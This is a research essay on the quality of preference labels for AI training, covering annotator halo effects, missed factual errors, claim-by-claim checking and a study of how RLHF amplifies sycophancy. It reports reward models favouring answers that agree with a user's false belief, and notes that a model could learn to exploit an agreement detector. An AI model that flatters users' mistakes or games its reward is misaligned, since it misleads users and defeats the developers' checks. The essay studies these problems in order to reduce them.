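Developers often ask annotators for separate ratings of accuracy, relevance and other criteria. This helps only if annotators can judge each criterion on its own. An annotator who likes a response as a whole may rate it higher on all of them, which psychologists call the halo effect.

Hosking and colleagues tested whether labels reflect the property being judged by occasionally showing a response under the wrong prompt. A guide to making sloe gin is irrelevant to someone who asked for a news summary, but the mismatch doesn't make it less accurate. Crowdworkers correctly marked the misplaced responses as less relevant, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. They did this even though the instructions said to judge each criterion separately and gave this situation as an example. They didn't mark more problems with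 repetition, formatting or refusals. Those problems are easy to see, so a bad first impression may matter most for criteria that take effort to check.

High correlations between ratings are much weaker evidence of a halo effect, because a good text is often good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore subtracts the score a statistical model predicts for each essay and rater, then checks whether the remainders for different criteria correlate. They will if raters who are unexpectedly generous about an essay's grammar also tend to be unexpectedly generous about its organisation. Among trained human raters, the raw scores for different criteria correlated at 0.54 to 0.74. The remainders correlated at only 0 to 0.26 in one analysis, but at 0.36 to 0.59 when the researchers analysed the same human raters together with AI judges. Because the results depend so much on the method,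 changing one property on purpose, as with the misplaced responses, gives a clearer answer.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who reduced a long list of criteria to a few overall impressions and took length and the number of references as signs of quality. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking about specific criteria separately, but the misplaced responses show that evaluators may still not judge each criterion separately.

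Some AI judges have a similar problem. Niwa and colleagues gave a small Japanese model claims, each with the passage needed to check it, and the model labeled 54% of them supported. When they added the question and the full response, it labeled 93% supported, although the instructions said to judge the claim alone. The labels from two leading commercial models changed much less.

### When people prefer agreement to accuracy

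Suppose a user writes, "I think sunlight takes three minutes to reach the Earth. Is that right?" One response says three minutes, and the other correctly says eight. Researchers could test whether labels are invariant to the user's belief by changing only the stated belief, from three minutes to eight. Annotators judging accuracy should prefer the second response in both cases. If some switch to it after the change because it agrees with the user, their labels reward sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is wrong.

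Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how such labels affect a model. In a simple case where all agreeing responses have one score and all correcting responses another, training changes the odds that the model agrees:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(score gap / β)

The score gap is the agreeing response's score minus the correcting response's score. As in direct preference optimization, β limits how far training can move the model. If 60% of annotators prefer the agreeing response, the gap is 0.41. At β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of agreeing by about 58, so a model that agreed with this mistake 20% of the time would then agree 94% of the time. A model that had agreed 1% of the time would reach 37%, and one that had never agreed would stay at zero.

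In practice, scores differ within each group. Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak training pressure, whether training increases or reduces agreement depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one. This average can be negative even when agreeing responses win most of the votes. Suppose they win 60% of the votes in each of nine comparisons and 1% in a tenth, where agreeing would be absurd. Their average share is 54%, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so training would slightly reduce agreement. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can reverse this result.

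To see how common the problem is, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the others, as predicted.

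This shows that existing reward models often favour agreement, but not how much of that comes from the labels, since a reward model can also fail to learn which answer is true. A 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. It found that people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after correcting for truthfulness and other qualities.

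Annotators may favor responses that agree with a mistaken user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important reason, the bias toward agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also chooses the response, as in the Helpful-Harmless conversations and on Chatbot Arena. Having someone else judge would then reduce it. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture. An experiment could test it by having prompt writers and other people judge the same pairs of responses.

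They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 20%. The correction changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing sycophancy from rising, but it requires a program that reliably recognises agreement. Users often only hint at their beliefs, and a model in training could learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

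### Why an inaccurate response wins

An annotator who prefers a response with a factual error may not have read the error, may have read it without recognising it, or may have recognised it and decided that other qualities mattered more. Researchers could tell these causes apart by pointing out the error after the choice and letting the annotator choose again. An annotator who keeps the original choice considers the error less important than the response's other qualities. If the annotator switches, researchers could check a recording of what they read to see whether they had skipped the sentence containing the error.

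People miss many errors even when they are asked to check a single sentence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked 475 crowdworkers whether individual sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate. The crowdworkers could search the web, and were right 75.1% of the time. Annotators also skip more words towards the end of a response, so some errors probably go unread.

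Specialists also have trouble when the material is hard. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level researchers checked claims in AI-written reports on questions from their own fields. Some claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the researchers knew that their full pay depended on passing such tests. They judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of these claims contained an error, so the researchers must have misjudged at least about a quarter of the faulty ones. Indifference to errors is an unlikely explanation, because the task was to find them.

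People can find false answers more convincing than true ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an AI's answer without sources or an explanation agreed with 78.2% of the incorrect answers and 67.2% of the correct ones. They also spent less time on the incorrect ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, and they warn against generalising from this result.

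The evidence is weakest for errors that annotators notice but forgive. Annotators may have forgiven errors when giving Hosking and colleagues' overall scores, since the instructions asked how happy they would be with the response as a user. But they didn't say which errors they had noticed. Developers need to know whether annotators missed errors or forgave them, because better sources help an annotator recognise an error but won't change the mind of someone who already knows about it and likes the response anyway.

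### What improves the judgements

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tested a page that breaks both responses into short claims and links similar ones. The table compares it with what Jain and colleagues and Huang and colleagues tried:

| Change | Study | Correct before | Correct after | Standard of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Jain and colleagues | 75.1% | 82.7% | High-quality human ratings |
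| Search results and quotations | Jain and colleagues | 69.3% | 73.3% | High-quality human ratings |
| Specialists review AI evidence | Huang and colleagues | 60.8% | 90.9% | Claims with known answers |
| Responses split into claims | Shi and colleagues | 61.6% | 66.3% | Original preference label |

The sizes of these gains can't be compared because the tasks and standards differ. For example, the search results were tested only on the 280 sentences for which an AI fact-checker's verdicts were least certain.

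**Experts and AI evidence.** Huang and colleagues' specialists first judged the claims alone. In four later rounds, AI systems that disagreed with the current verdict submitted evidence, and the specialists decided which side had the better case. The improvement is large, but the specialists also reconsidered their verdicts several times. A comparison group that did so without AI evidence would show how much reconsidering alone helped.

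**Sources and AI critiques.** Jain and colleagues compared several kinds of help from their AI fact-checker. Showing people only its search results and quotations raised their accuracy when the AI was right and didn't lower it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when it was right but also led people to repeat its mistakes, so overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Showing two opposing AI arguments also made no significant difference. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the AI's own guess was wrong.

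In the most accurate method, the AI judged the sentences it was confident about, and the majority verdict of people shown search results and quotations decided the rest. This was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. When crowdworkers from the same pool had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made the workers less accurate. A developer would have to keep testing whether such help still improves accuracy.

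**Marking errors before choosing.** Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores followed the marked errors more closely when the people giving the scores had checked for errors first. They interpret this as priming: the checklist made people give errors more weight. But in this comparison, the scores and marks also came from the same person, which would make them agree more even without priming.

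People asked to mark errors also mark passages that are correct. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed the attention checks, and slightly more than half of the marked passages that experts reviewed contained no error. The researchers suspect that people marked information as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in a long source text. Paying more for accuracy may not solve this. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference when annotators corrected an AI's work.

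With Shi and colleagues' page, which splits responses into claims, 160 people took 18 seconds longer per comparison and agreed more often with the original labels from the Helpful-Harmless dataset. Those labels were themselves crowdworkers' preferences, so agreeing with them more often may or may not reflect better judgement. Each person judged only ten pairs, all from the same small set.

### Checking every claim

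The most thorough approach is to check each claim against sources. *VISTA* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 for annotators who did this with reference documents, far above the 0.25 for choices between whole responses in PreferRead.

Niwa and colleagues checked 1,913 claims from 170 AI responses to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media:

1. A language model split each response into claims that annotators could check on their own.
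2. A search collected up to ten web pages per claim, only from approved sources such as government sites and newspapers.
3. Three professional annotators decided whether the pages supported the claim, refuted it or didn't settle the matter, as of a stated date. The date matters because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time.
4. They also marked whether the claim answered the question directly, added related information or was irrelevant.

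Two more annotators rechecked 50 of the claims, and all three labels agreed on factuality for 94% of them. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. The two annotators received the passage behind the original verdict, so the figure measures how often people agree on what a passage proves. They might agree less if each had to find the evidence. For 29% of all claims, the collected pages didn't settle the question.

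Checking a claim cost about $7.50 and took the three annotators a total of nine minutes. At 11 claims per response, checking a pair of responses would cost about $170, compared with about 90 cents for three annotators' choices in PreferRead. Checking only the claims that directly answer the question, about a quarter of the total, would reduce the cost to roughly $43 per pair.

To turn verdicts on individual claims into a preference label, someone has to decide how much each claim matters, even if every verdict is correct. One of the questions was whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. A response that wrongly says there is a fee but gets ten background facts right has fewer errors than one that answers correctly but gets two background facts wrong. Counting errors would favour the first response, although the second is more useful to the person asking.

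Developers can sometimes test whether a response works. For a bread recipe, they could have people bake the bread. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) recommends grounding evaluation in concrete tasks, because naively collected preferences in machine translation rewarded superficial qualities.

### When preference is the right target

For some requests, the developer wants to know the overall preference. If a user asks for a wedding toast, a hesitant tone can ruin it, so the label should reflect the tone rather than a count of factual claims. Shi and colleagues say their page is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence, and one of their participants warned that it could keep people from reading the text as a whole.

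Jain and colleagues argue that humans are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences, which is true when people judge what they themselves like. But a crowdworker who picks a toast for a stranger's wedding is guessing what the couple and their guests would enjoy, and can guess wrong. The user who asked for the toast would be the best judge, but having users label responses to their own requests could make the labels more sycophantic when a user is mistaken about a fact.

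Many requests involve both taste and fact. For example, someone frightened by a medical diagnosis may want a gentle response, but the gentler of two responses may give the wrong dose. The developer could collect two judgments instead of a single preference label, by asking which response has the better tone and having someone with access to sources check the dose. The developer would then decide how to weigh the two.
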